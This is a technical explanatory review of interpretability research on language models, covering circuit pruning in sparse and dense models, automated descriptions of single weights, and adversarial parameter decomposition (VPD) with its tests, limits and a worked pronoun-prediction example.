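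The researcher concluded that the pruning method is flawed and that the results are weak evidence about whether sparse training is a promising direction. They also ablated nodes by setting them to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, and later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. So the tests don't show how often OpenAI's own circuits are misleading. The string and bracket circuits have support that doesn't depend on the pruned model, including tests on the full model and, for brackets, correct predictions of the full model's mistakes. The 16-fold difference in circuit size has no such support, because it depends on what pruning finds in each model. A fairer comparison would need a pruning method that avoids these shortcuts, for example through adversarial ablation, which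 switches off the supposedly irrelevant parts in the most damaging combination.

### Whether sparse and dense models share circuits

For sparse models to teach us about ordinary ones, the two should solve tasks in similar ways. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) looked for circuits common to dense models and models in which 75% of the weights are zero. The models have about 416 million parameters and predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Four of the nine tasks need a single rule, and five combine rules.

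For each task, Sheng and Fu compared the ten attention heads with the most connections in each model's circuit. The average overlap was 0.67 when their program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, but 0.03 when they broke ties at random in the same circuits. The rule mattered because many heads had equal numbers of connections. If 100 heads tie for the top places in both models, numerical order picks the same ten twice and gives an overlap of 1, while picking at random gives about 0.05.

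They also grouped connections by layer, by the type of part at each end, and by whether those parts also belonged to the circuits for single rules. The overlap between the ten highest-scoring groups was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random selection that took the scores into account. Ranking heads by how much ablating them hurt the model gave an overlap of only 0.006.

These results give no evidence that the dense and sparse models use the same heads. But a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so heads that do the same job in the two models can have different numbers. We would therefore expect low overlap between numbered heads even if both models used the same algorithm. Comparing groups avoids this problem because it ignores the numbers, but it is too coarse to identify an algorithm. In one example that Sheng and Fu drew for both models, the information followed the same rough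 path from early reads to a late attention output, but it passed through different parts in each model.

Sparsity at this level didn't produce circuits small enough to draw in full. In the models that Sheng and Fu trained on more varied prompts, even the most compact type of circuit contained between 51% and 78% of the available nodes, averaged over models from dense to 90% zeros. Sparsity didn't reduce accuracy either. After reinforcement learning on the original prompts, the dense models solved 94% of the problems and the 75% sparse models solved 96%. The share of nonzero weights in these models is hundreds of times that in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so these results are a poor guide to the effects of extreme sparsity.

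One result does suggest some separation between tasks. For each proof that combines rules, Sheng and Fu ablated the nodes in its circuit that were not in the circuits for the single rules. In a 75% sparse model, accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. Li and Subramani had found such a separation only for addition, but they used much larger units and unrelated tasks.

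### When a single weight matters

A task circuit tells us what 9 edges do when a string has to be closed. Another way to read the model is to take any edge and ask on which text it matters at all. According to Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim began to do this with random nonzero weights from OpenAI's Python model. They wanted to know whether someone could write a short Python function that correctly predicts when a given weight matters. The resulting study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), automates the search with a language model:

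1. Set the weight to zero, run the model on a large sample of text, and record where its predictions change most.
2. Show these places to a language model, which proposes up to 100 short functions. Each one looks at the current token and its neighbours and returns true or false.
3. Test each function by restoring the weight only where the function returns true, and then only where it returns false.
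4. Take the best function and test it again on text that the language model has not seen.

The two tests in step 3 give two numbers:

recovery = 1 − (L_true − L) / (L_zero − L)

inverse = 1 − (L_false − L) / (L_zero − L)

L is the loss of the intact model and L_zero is the loss without the weight. L_true is the loss when the weight is active only where the function returns true, and L_false is the loss when it is active only where the function returns false. A function passes if recovery is at least 0.75 and inverse is at most 0.25. It must also return true on no more than half of the text, since a function that is true everywhere would restore the weight's full effect without explaining anything about it.

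Suppose the loss is 2.0000 with the weight and 2.0040 without it. If restoring the weight only where the function returns true gives 2.0005, recovery is 1 − 0.0005/0.0040, or about 0.88. If restoring it only where the function returns false gives 2.0036, inverse is 0.10. The function passes, because nearly all of the weight's effect on the loss occurs where the function returns true. A function that returned true at random on half of the text would score about 0.5 on both and fail.

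One weight in the Python model matters only at the words "import" and "from", with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. Most functions are about this simple. They check whether the current token is a digit or belongs to a short list, and some also depend on the previous word. A list can be arbitrary, such as the word pieces "th", "ode" and "b", so a weight can pass without representing a single concept.

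### What one held-out check leaves in

The study applied the method to two sparse models and two dense ones. The first sparse model was OpenAI's, and the second came from the replication with English stories, along with a dense model trained on the same text. Pythia-70M was the other dense model. The published abstract and a later version of the paper give different results:

| | Abstract: one held-out check | Later version: repeated checks |
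|---|---|---|
| Sparse models | 17–35% | 12–31% |
| Dense models | 5–9% | near zero |

The figures are shares of the nonzero weights that the study sampled. Those in the abstract match a test on a single new sample of text. For the later version, the researchers used ten separate samples and required a weight to score reliably higher than an uninterpretable one would. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted from sample to sample. In Pythia-70M, only 47% did, so many of its weights had passed because of a lucky sample. The stricter test therefore excluded some of the weights that had passed in the sparse models and almost all of those in the dense ones.

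OpenAI's model has the higher rate of the two sparse models, 31%. But it has no dense counterpart trained on Python, and code may be easier to describe with short functions than stories are. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, where the rate is 12% for the sparse model and almost zero for the dense one.

These rates also depend on the language model that writes the functions. Across four language models, the share of weights that passed varied by up to about 30 percentage points, and more weights passed with stronger models. The four networks stayed in the same order, so the study is still good evidence that weights are easier to describe in sparse models, but 12–31% isn't a fixed property of the networks.

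### What the task didn't show

One of the weights that the study examined belongs to the string-closing circuit. It lowers the probability of a closing quotation mark while the string still has to continue. The prompts in Gao and colleagues' task always stop where the string should close, so they can't reveal this role. The weight also shows that the method's results can depend on how much context the functions can use. It would have counted as uninterpretable if they had been limited to the current token. The best such function scored −0.98, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. When the functions could use context from up to eight tokens back, the best score rose to 0.83.

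Examining single weights can also correct a neuron's label. One neuron in the sparse story model is active at verbs such as "announced" and "whispered", so its activations alone would suggest that it detects speech verbs. It has 86 nonzero input weights. Among the 20 with the largest effects, six raise its activity at speech verbs, three lower it at verbs of thought such as "believed", and seven respond to punctuation between clauses. The effects of the other 66 were too small to analyse. A neuron can also carry two meanings even with few connections. Lin and colleagues point to one in OpenAI's model whose strongest positive activations are at the keyword "for" and whose strongest negative ones are at the function "sorted".

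### The weights without a description

In the later version of the study, between 69% and 88% of the sampled nonzero weights in the sparse models have no description that passes. These weights may still be meaningful, because the functions can't detect, for example, whether a word refers to a person, and can't use information from much earlier in the text. The bracket circuit depends on an average over the whole text so far, so functions limited to the previous eight tokens could easily miss what its weights do.

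Many of the unexplained weights also have tiny effects. Zeroing a weight changes the average loss by anywhere from about 10⁻³ to less than 10⁻⁶, and weights with larger effects are more likely to have a valid description. The unexplained weights could still matter together. If effects added up, a thousand weights with an effect of 10⁻⁶ each would matter as much as one with an effect of 10⁻³. But effects may not add up, since one weight may compensate when another is zeroed, as in self-repair.

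The researchers note that the great majority of parameters in these models have an explanation if one counts the zeros. A zero means that two parts don't affect each other directly, which is useful to know when tracing a circuit. But the nonzero weights do all of the computation, and most of them lack an explanation.

Even a valid description covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. We may know that a weight matters at "import" but not which words it makes more likely afterwards. To find out, we would have to follow the weight's effect through the rest of the model, where most connections have no description yet.

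The study also tests each description with all other weights in place. A whole-network account would have to pass a harder test, in which the model still predicts ordinary text well when all the described weights are restricted at once, each active only where it should be according to its description. Most weights are undescribed, so anyone running that test today would have to leave those weights active everywhere, and the result would mainly show how much the model depends on them.

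## Splitting all the weights of a small language model into parts

An account of a whole network has to keep working when many parts are switched off at once, not just one weight at a time. adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) trains its parts to pass this kind of test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies VPD to an ordinary dense four-layer language model, without choosing a particular task. This is the most thorough attempt yet to meet the requirements for a whole-network decomposition.

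VPD builds on two earlier methods. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which splits the vector of all a network's weights into a sum of parts, only a few of which the network needs on any input. But each part was as large as the whole network, and the results depended on guessing in advance how many parts an average input needs. APD also chose the parts using gradient-based attribution scores, which are often inaccurate. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced APD with SPD, which uses much smaller parts. SPD trains a second network to predict which parts matter on an input, and checks the predictions by ablating the other parts by random amounts. Both methods recovered the known mechanisms of toy models. On language models, however, random ablation was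 too weak a check, because ablating some combinations of supposedly irrelevant parts still ruined the output.

### The four demands

VPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent consists of two vectors, V and U. It takes the dot product of the incoming activation x with V, then multiplies U by the result. If V = (1, 0), U = (0, 2) and x = (3, 5), the dot product is 3 and the output is (0, 6). A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so VPD can separate features in superposition. In the earlier example of three features stored in two neurons, each feature could have its own subcomponent.

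The first demand is that the subcomponents add up to the model's weights. For each weight matrix W, the remaining difference is

Δ = W − (sum of U_c V_cᵀ over all subcomponents c)

and VPD penalises its size:

L_sum = (1/N) × (sum of the squared entries of every Δ)

where N is the number of weights. VPD also treats Δ as an extra part that the model should never need.

The second demand is that the model needs few subcomponents on any input. Each subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token position. A value of 0 means that one can remove the subcomponent there, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. A value of 1 means that one can't. The loss adds up these values:

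L_few = (1/n) × (sum of gᵖ over all tokens and subcomponents)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. The lower p is, the closer the sum comes to a count of the subcomponents in use.

A second transformer predicts all the importance values from the model's activations. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study, and it can use later tokens that aren't yet available to that model. So VPD identifies which weights matter on an input, but the rule for when they matter is inside a larger network that nobody has interpreted. The ablations do at least penalise that network's wrong predictions.

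The third demand is mechanistic faithfulness: one must be able to remove the unneeded subcomponents in any combination. VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so the subcomponent may be absent, present or anything in between. VPD runs the model with the masked weights W′ and measures

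L_match = KL(predictions with W, predictions with W′)

The KL divergence is 0 if the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. VPD computes this loss once with random values of r and once with adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser adjusts the values of r to make the loss as large as possible.

The fourth demand is simplicity. A rank-one matrix is already simple, but it can still do two unrelated jobs, for example one when the activation points along V and another when it points the opposite way. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a subcomponent is important:

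L_rare = (1/n) × (sum over subcomponents of s × log₂(1 + s))

where s is the sum of gᵖ over all tokens in the batch. Suppose a subcomponent is important on 1,000 tokens, 500 for each of two jobs. Splitting it in two leaves L_few unchanged, since 500 + 500 = 1,000. But the sum in L_rare falls from 1,000 × log₂(1,001), about 9,970, to 2 × 500 × log₂(501), about 8,970. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that this is the best penalty, and they know of no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

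Training minimises a weighted sum of the five losses:

0.5 × L_match (adversarial) + 0.5 × L_match (random) + 0.0002 × L_few + 0.0001 × L_rare + 10⁷ × L_sum

### Parts that cancel each other

The third demand is much stricter than the usual test of a circuit, which ablates everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose that one subcomponent adds 2 to the logit of "are", another subtracts 2, and the logit is 3. Removing both leaves it at 3, but removing only the first lowers it to 1, and removing only the second raises it to 5. Ablating both together would make them look unimportant, although each changes what the model computes. Under VPD, both have to count as important. This increases L_few, which also pushes training toward a different split of the weights without the cancellation.

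Random masks detect such pairs only weakly. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each with one part that adds 0.1 to the logit and one that subtracts 0.1, and every part has an importance of 0. Random masks weaken some of the positive parts and some of the negative ones, so most of the changes cancel and the logit typically moves by about 0.4. An optimiser can keep all the positive parts and remove all the negative ones, which moves the logit by 10.

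### A lookup table that fits every input

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the need for the third demand with an obviously worthless decomposition. It has a separate part for each training input, which produces the model's output on that input and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One leftover part, which is never important, makes the sum of the parts equal to the model's weights. The result is a lookup table that reproduces every training output using one part per input, but one could build it without looking inside the model, and it wouldn't work on new inputs.

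A model with a single weight shows what goes wrong. The weight is 2, so the model doubles its input, and the training inputs are 1 and 3. The table has a part with weight 2 for the input 1, another with weight 2 for the input 3, and a leftover part with weight −2. The three add up to the model's weight of 2. Each input gets the right output, 2 or 6, when only its own part is switched on. But if the part for 3 stays on while the model processes 1, the total weight is 4 and the output is 4. If the leftover part stays on instead, the output is 0. Removing the unneeded parts in different combinations therefore shows that the table has split one mechanism, doubling, into separate parts for separate numbers.

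The same demand makes it possible to join explanations. Let S₁ be the set of parts that explains the model's output on input x₁, and S₂ the set for x₂. If unneeded parts really are harmless, the union of the two sets should work for both inputs:

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

where f(x | S) is the output on x when only the parts in S are switched on. The lookup table fails, because the union of its two parts has a weight of 4 and gives 4 and 12 instead of 2 and 6.

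Task circuits don't have this guarantee. For example, Mondorf and colleagues' combined circuit for repeating and reversing strings was worse at repeating than the repeat circuit alone. If a decomposition met the union condition, researchers could explain single prompts, combine those explanations into an account of a behaviour such as closing brackets, and continue towards the whole model. The scope of an explanation would then depend on how many inputs they had worked through, and a task dataset wouldn't have to fix it in advance.

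### The parts of a four-layer model

The model has 67 million parameters and was trained on the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, papers and code. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 weight matrices, six per layer, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 of these are in use, meaning their average importance is above one in a million. An average of 205 subcomponents have an importance above zero at each token position, or 2.1% of those in use.

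The full list of subcomponents may be no shorter than the list of weights. Each subcomponent consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so all 9,972 contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights in the 24 matrices. But the 205 subcomponents needed at one position contain at most 800,000 numbers, less than 3% of the number of weights.

Many subcomponents have roles simple enough to describe in a few words. In the second layer, one subcomponent in the key matrix is important at the word "it", and another is important at words that often come before "is", such as "there". One in the value matrix is important at "and", "or" and "but".

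A single subcomponent can also act in several attention heads. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are important at nearly every token and together direct attention to recent tokens. One head in this layer would qualify as a previous token head, like two of the heads in the indirect-object circuit, but the same pair of subcomponents has a similar effect in several other heads. Removing the pair's interaction eliminates attention to recent tokens in every head that had a fair amount of it, while removing other query subcomponents changes this attention very little. If other models work this way, a circuit with whole heads as nodes would list one mechanism as several previous token heads.

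To check whether VPD avoids splitting mechanisms as the lookup table does, the researchers gave it from half to four times as many subcomponents. The number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. When they gave transcoders more features, the number in use grew almost in proportion. They also found that 57% of the features in a small per-layer transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because VPD's subcomponents often have no close match in another run.

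When the researchers repeated VPD from different random starting points, a subcomponent's U or V vector had an average similarity of only about 0.5 to its best match in another run, where 1 would mean the same direction. Untrained vectors score 0.13. Transcoders with their usual training score higher, at 0.81 for the per-layer type and 0.61 for the cross-layer type. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, the 9,972 subcomponents would be one of several possible accounts of the model, and a statement about a particular subcomponent may not hold in another run.

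### How much of the model the parts reproduce

The first test measures how well the model predicts text when only some parts are kept. The loss in this table is the average negative log probability the model gives to the correct next token. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss. Every row except the first leaves out Δ.

| Parts kept | Loss | Training compute recovered |
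|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by about a fifth. The reduced model still generates text mostly similar to the original's. But the original model already predicted this well after 12% of its training, and the remaining 88% improved the loss by only 0.23. A decomposition could therefore miss much of what the model learned in that 88% and still come close to its loss. Bushnaq had described this problem with the example of GPT-2 and GPT-4, and the training-compute column shows it. The only similar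 figure the researchers know of is 10%, from an experiment that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder. They warn that the two models may not be comparable.

The unneeded subcomponents evidently have some effect together. Switching all of them on lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.72, and even switching them on by random amounts lowers it to 2.84. Importance is supposed to measure whether a subcomponent affects the output, so importance values of exactly 0 are only approximately right.

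Adversarial ablation is the harder test. An optimiser starts from new values of r and adjusts them step by step to do the most damage. It can reduce only the parts to which VPD assigns less than full importance.

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so with 160 steps or more, the masked model is much worse than random guessing. After 20 steps, it still produces text that makes some sense. The decomposition fails the third demand as strictly worded, because one can't remove some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts.

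### How much robustness to demand

Training until no such combination exists would be a mistake. In a network with superposition, each inactive circuit adds a little noise to the output. The noise is harmless because the contributions mostly cancel, like the 100 pairs that add and subtract 0.1. But an optimiser with complete freedom can remove the contributions on one side, so that the rest add up to a large error. To prevent this, VPD would have to mark every inactive circuit as important, and its explanation of each input would no longer be short.

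Bushnaq and colleagues therefore restrict the optimiser. In the tests above, it must use the same value of r for each subcomponent across all 128 sequences in a batch, so it can't tune the ablation to the noise on one sequence. A combination that does damage under this restriction is more likely to reveal a systematic flaw. Training uses a version that needs less compute, which keeps one set of values from batch to batch and updates it three times on each batch.

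They have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which ablations someone would realistically perform, and on which texts. If a decomposition holds up under those, its failures under other combinations of ablations and texts may not matter. This is sensible for editing a model, but it brings back a choice that whole-network decompositions were meant to avoid. A decomposition would be good enough for some purposes and not others, just as a task circuit is faithful on some prompts and not others. The number of optimisation steps isn't a natural scale for robustness either, since a better optimiser could do the same damage in fewer steps.

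The ablations that matter for joining explanations are much milder than the worst case, because the union of the parts for two inputs switches on a few hundred extra subcomponents that aren't chosen to cause damage. The losses in the first table are encouraging because they fall as more of the unneeded subcomponents are switched on. But those losses are averages over many tokens, and the union condition has to hold for each input. The researchers say it remains unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for joining explanations.

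The researchers also edited a subcomponent in the third layer that is important where the model is about to complete an emoticon. They changed its U vector so that the model would write "o" more often, and compared this edit with LoRA, a standard way of retraining a model by adding a small correction to its weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding tokens less than the edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The researchers call their example cherry-picked, because they chose a behaviour that seemed to have its own subcomponents.

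### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLP blocks at once. With each method's standard training, VPD raised the loss less for a given number of active parts, whether counted per matrix or per MLP block, and for a given total number of active parameters.

Part of this advantage comes from the training objective. VPD is trained on the model's final predictions, which the comparison also measures, but transcoders normally are not trained on them. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final predictions too, the advantage disappeared. The best of these transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with at least 0.32 for VPD.

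But those transcoders did well only under their training conditions. When the transcoders replace the MLP blocks, each one can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of the transcoders before it. An accurate copy of each MLP block should work about equally well in both cases.

| Method | Rise in loss, original activations | Rise in loss, activations with earlier errors |
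|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | about 0.32 to 0.42 | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

Transcoders trained with earlier errors had apparently learned to correct for them, which the original MLP blocks don't do. This is good evidence that a replacement can achieve a low loss on the final predictions without computing them as the original model does. VPD's stability is evidence in its favour, but its training already includes a wide range of partial ablations, so both tests are closer to its training conditions than to those of the transcoders.

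Another research group, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), got much worse results when it tried VPD on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, they decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models. They then gave a language model five pieces of text, four of which activated the same part, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. With VPD's parts, the language model was right 37% of the time for GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma 2 2B and 22% for Qwen3-8B. With parts from their own method, ASPD, it was right between 57% and 68% of the time. They also found that removing the VPD parts that most affected a chosen feature had an effect no more specific to that feature than removing random parts.

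Bushnaq and colleagues had found VPD's subcomponents in their own model about as coherent as the features of ordinary transcoders, once they ignored importance values below 0.1. Cao and colleagues tried the same threshold, but the scores in the two larger models stayed near chance. This raises serious doubt about whether VPD works on larger models, but Cao and colleagues developed a rival method and tested only one matrix per model. VPD also has several settings that usually need tuning for each new model, so the poor results could be due to the settings rather than the method itself.

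ASPD also solves an easier problem. It trains its parts to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, but doesn't require them to add up to the weights or to be removable in any combination. When Cao and colleagues added those two requirements to another of their methods, most of its scores fell. So making parts readable may partly conflict with making them safe to combine.

They also applied ASPD to all 72 weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small, without using any indirect-object labels. They found parts with matching roles in the heads of Wang and colleagues' circuit. For example, a repeated-name part in head 3.0 and an induction part in head 5.5 both feed into S-inhibition head 8.6. A decomposition made without a task can therefore recover pieces of a known task circuit. They knew which heads to examine, though, so the result doesn't show that someone could have discovered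 the circuit this way.

### What still depends on data, and what is left out

VPD needs no task dataset, but it learns the importance values, and with them the boundaries between parts, from samples of the Pile. If two mechanisms are always active on the same tokens there, the losses do little to separate them. If a mechanism never affects the output on the Pile, the losses don't push VPD to give it a part of its own. Its weights are still in the sum, either in Δ or in subcomponents that seem unneeded, but nobody would notice them. In Olah's comparison with proteins, VPD starts from the full table of affinities and uses ordinary mixtures to determine how to divide it.

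The decomposition also leaves out the table that turns tokens into vectors. The model uses this table again at the end to turn vectors into predictions. The table contains about 39 million of the 67 million parameters. It may be easier to interpret than the rest because each row belongs to one token.

The nonlinear steps are a more important omission. Suppose that two subcomponents, A and B, each add 1 to the input of a neuron whose output is max(0, input − 1). The neuron is active only when both are present, so it computes "A and B". VPD would mark both subcomponents as important, but the list of parts doesn't show that both are required. Bushnaq and colleagues draw graphs of how strongly subcomponents influence each other, including for a single pronoun prediction, but acknowledge that these graphs aren't the computation itself. Calculating the output from such a graph still requires the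 original model.

They hope that these interactions will be manageable. If a network stores the location of the Eiffel Tower and a method for counting months in the same MLP block, training should discourage the two from interfering with each other. As a first check, they measured how often two subcomponents send large inputs to the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs rarely did. Many of the exceptions were related subcomponents, or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. The second layer had particularly many interactions, which may mean that the decomposition went wrong there. The measure is crude and doesn't show how much any interaction affects the output.

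### Decomposing for one kind of text

Decomposing a large model with VPD would take an enormous amount of computation. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose applying it to a subset of the data, to find only the parts the model needs for that subset. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) worked out how to do this in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*.

Vigouroux and Sharkey train on the chosen text and ordinary text at the same time. The chosen text is a narrow dataset, so its activations vary in only a few directions. If the method ran on that text alone, the parts could do anything in the other directions without affecting the losses. They would reproduce the chosen outputs but have unpredictable effects on different text. On ordinary text, Δ stays switched on and handles whatever the chosen text doesn't need. On the chosen text, the optimiser can remove Δ, so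 the subcomponents have to reproduce the outputs without it.

They tried this on the same four-layer model with CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. The decomposition took about 7% as much computation as the full one and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model with only these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. In English, it tended to repeat "the". Some subcomponents were surprisingly specific, such as one that is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

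The researchers decomposed a 12-layer model on just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers normally complete with "np" and "pd". They then took two pairs of subcomponents, each with one subcomponent for each prompt, and swapped the U vectors within each pair. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed. This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because the training doesn't optimise for swaps. The researchers tried only these two pairs.

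Choosing the text makes this method more like finding a task circuit, though it still doesn't need a counterfactual prompt or a pair of answers to compare, and the parts still have to reproduce the model's full predictions. The choice of text affects which parts the method finds. On the two import prompts, it found 77 subcomponents in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition uses 1,708. The number is smaller partly because subcomponents that always act together on the chosen text can merge into one. To get finer parts, researchers need to include text on which those parts act separately.

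The method can also miss mechanisms that duplicate each other. If either of two mechanisms is enough for the right answer, training can mark one as important and leave the other in Δ, where removing it changes nothing. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for such cases by removing each subcomponent twice, once from the full model and once from the model with only the active parts. If removing a subcomponent does damage only in the second case, something outside the active parts must be able to replace it. They found preliminary signs of this for CSS but not for the import prompts. Full decompositions have the same weakness, because a spare mechanism with an importance of 0 satisfies all four demands. In GPT-2 small, VPD could therefore leave out the backup name movers on every prompt where the regular ones are enough.

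## One pronoun prediction explained with 6 parts and with 150

Vigouroux and Sharkey restricted VPD to one kind of text, but researchers can also use a finished decomposition to explain the prediction of a single word. Bushnaq and colleagues asked why their four-layer model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". To make this prediction, the model has to predict a pronoun, use the fact that the word before "lost" is "princess", and associate princesses with female pronouns. The researchers looked for the subcomponents behind the prediction with two pruning methods, one of which kept 6 subcomponents and the other 150.

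### Two ways to prune

VPD's own importance values are too broad for this question, because they cover the model's predictions at every position. At the average of 205 subcomponents per position, the three words up to "lost" would involve about 600, counting a subcomponent again at each position where it is important. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore froze the subcomponents and trained new importance values for this one prompt. They started from VPD's values and could drop subcomponents but not add any. The new values minimise

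−log(probability of "her" after "lost") + c × L_few

where L_few is the same penalty on the number of important subcomponents as in VPD's training, and c sets its weight.

The two methods treat the other subcomponents differently when measuring the probability of "her". The simpler method multiplies each subcomponent by its importance, which removes all those with an importance of 0 at the same time. The stricter method measures the probability twice, once with random amounts of the unneeded subcomponents and once with four steps of adversarial ablation aimed at making "her" unlikely.

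| | Pruned without adversarial ablation | Pruned with adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents kept | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her", each subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability with random amounts of the rest | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Probability under adversarial ablation of the rest | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The 6-part graph does very well on an ordinary test, but adding some combination of the other subcomponents reduces the probability of "her" to almost zero. Without them, the graph gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, and adding them in random amounts raises that probability further.

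The two graphs also differ in the penalty c, which was 1.0 for the small graph and 0.09 for the large one, and this could account for some of the gap between 6 and 150 parts. But the penalty explains little in the second example, where the model has to close the bracket in "< u , v". Pruning kept 14 parts without adversarial ablation (c = 0.1) and 158 with it (c = 0.05). For the same bracket two tokens earlier, after "u", adversarial pruning kept 162 parts even with c at 0.1. Random ablation isn't an adequate substitute for adversarial ablation. A third graph for the princess prompt, pruned with random amounts only, had 14 parts and also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial ablation.

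### The two pathways

To see how the parts work together, Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how strongly each source s affects each target t:

attr(s→t) = g_s × a_s × ∂a_t/∂a_s

Here a is a subcomponent's activation and g its importance. They block the derivative from passing through any other subcomponent, so it measures only the direct effect. The six parts then form two pathways:

1. At "princess", two parts in the first layer's MLP block respond to the word. A part of the last layer's value matrix reads the result, and a part of the same layer's output matrix writes it at "lost", where it raises "her".
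2. At "lost", two parts in the third layer's MLP block respond to the verb and raise pronouns that could follow it.

A test that doesn't depend on pruning gives good evidence for the first pathway. Removing only the output-matrix part from the full model changed the most likely next word from "her" to "his". The evidence for the second pathway comes from where its parts are important. In "I'd like to do something like this", one of them is important at "do" and at the first "like", but not at the second "like", which isn't a verb. The labels don't fit perfectly, though. One MLP part in the first pathway is active on female names and text about women, but also in other contexts, many of them scientific.

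The small graph doesn't explain why information moves from "princess" to "lost", because it contains no query or key parts. With all of those removed, a head can't favor one word over another, so it should attend equally to "The", "princess" and "lost". The pruned pronoun circuit in the sparse story model had the same fault. In the 150-part graph, the last layer uses a key part that is important at almost every word, so "lost" probably attends to "princess" simply because it is the previous word.

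### Raising one word without suppressing others

According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six parts are enough to make "her" likely, but they don't suppress other computations that favour different words. As an invented example, suppose the only candidates are "her" and "the", and the six parts give "her" a logit of 3. Elsewhere in the model, one group of parts (P) raises the logit of "the" by 6 and another (S) lowers it by 5.

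| Parts switched on | Logit of "her" | Logit of "the" | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |
| The six only | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| The six and P | 3 | 6 | 0.05 |
| The six and S | 3 | −5 | over 0.999 |

Removing P and S together makes "her" slightly more likely, so pruning without adversarial ablation drops both. Adversarial ablation switches P back on without S, which makes "the" more likely than "her", so pruning with adversarial ablation has to keep S. This pruning doesn't have to keep P, because the loss is lower when "her" is more likely, and "her" is most likely in the last row of the table.

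This may be why the 150-part graph gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when everything else is off. It could contain many parts that lower the probability of other words but not the parts that raise it. Bushnaq and colleagues describe another version of the loss that compares all the predictions after "lost" with the full model's. That version would penalise this overshoot, but they didn't use it for these graphs. So even the 150-part graph doesn't explain why the full model gives "her" a probability of only 0.586. The graph's probability falls to 0.443 under adversarial ablation, which they take as a sign that it still misses some of the relevant computation.

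### A lady and a prince

The small graph also predicts "her" after "The lady lost", where the same six parts at the same positions give it a probability of 0.895. With random amounts of the other parts, the probability is 0.275, compared with 0.969 for the princess prompt. The researchers don't report the full model's probability for "The lady lost", so it is unclear whether 0.275 is low.

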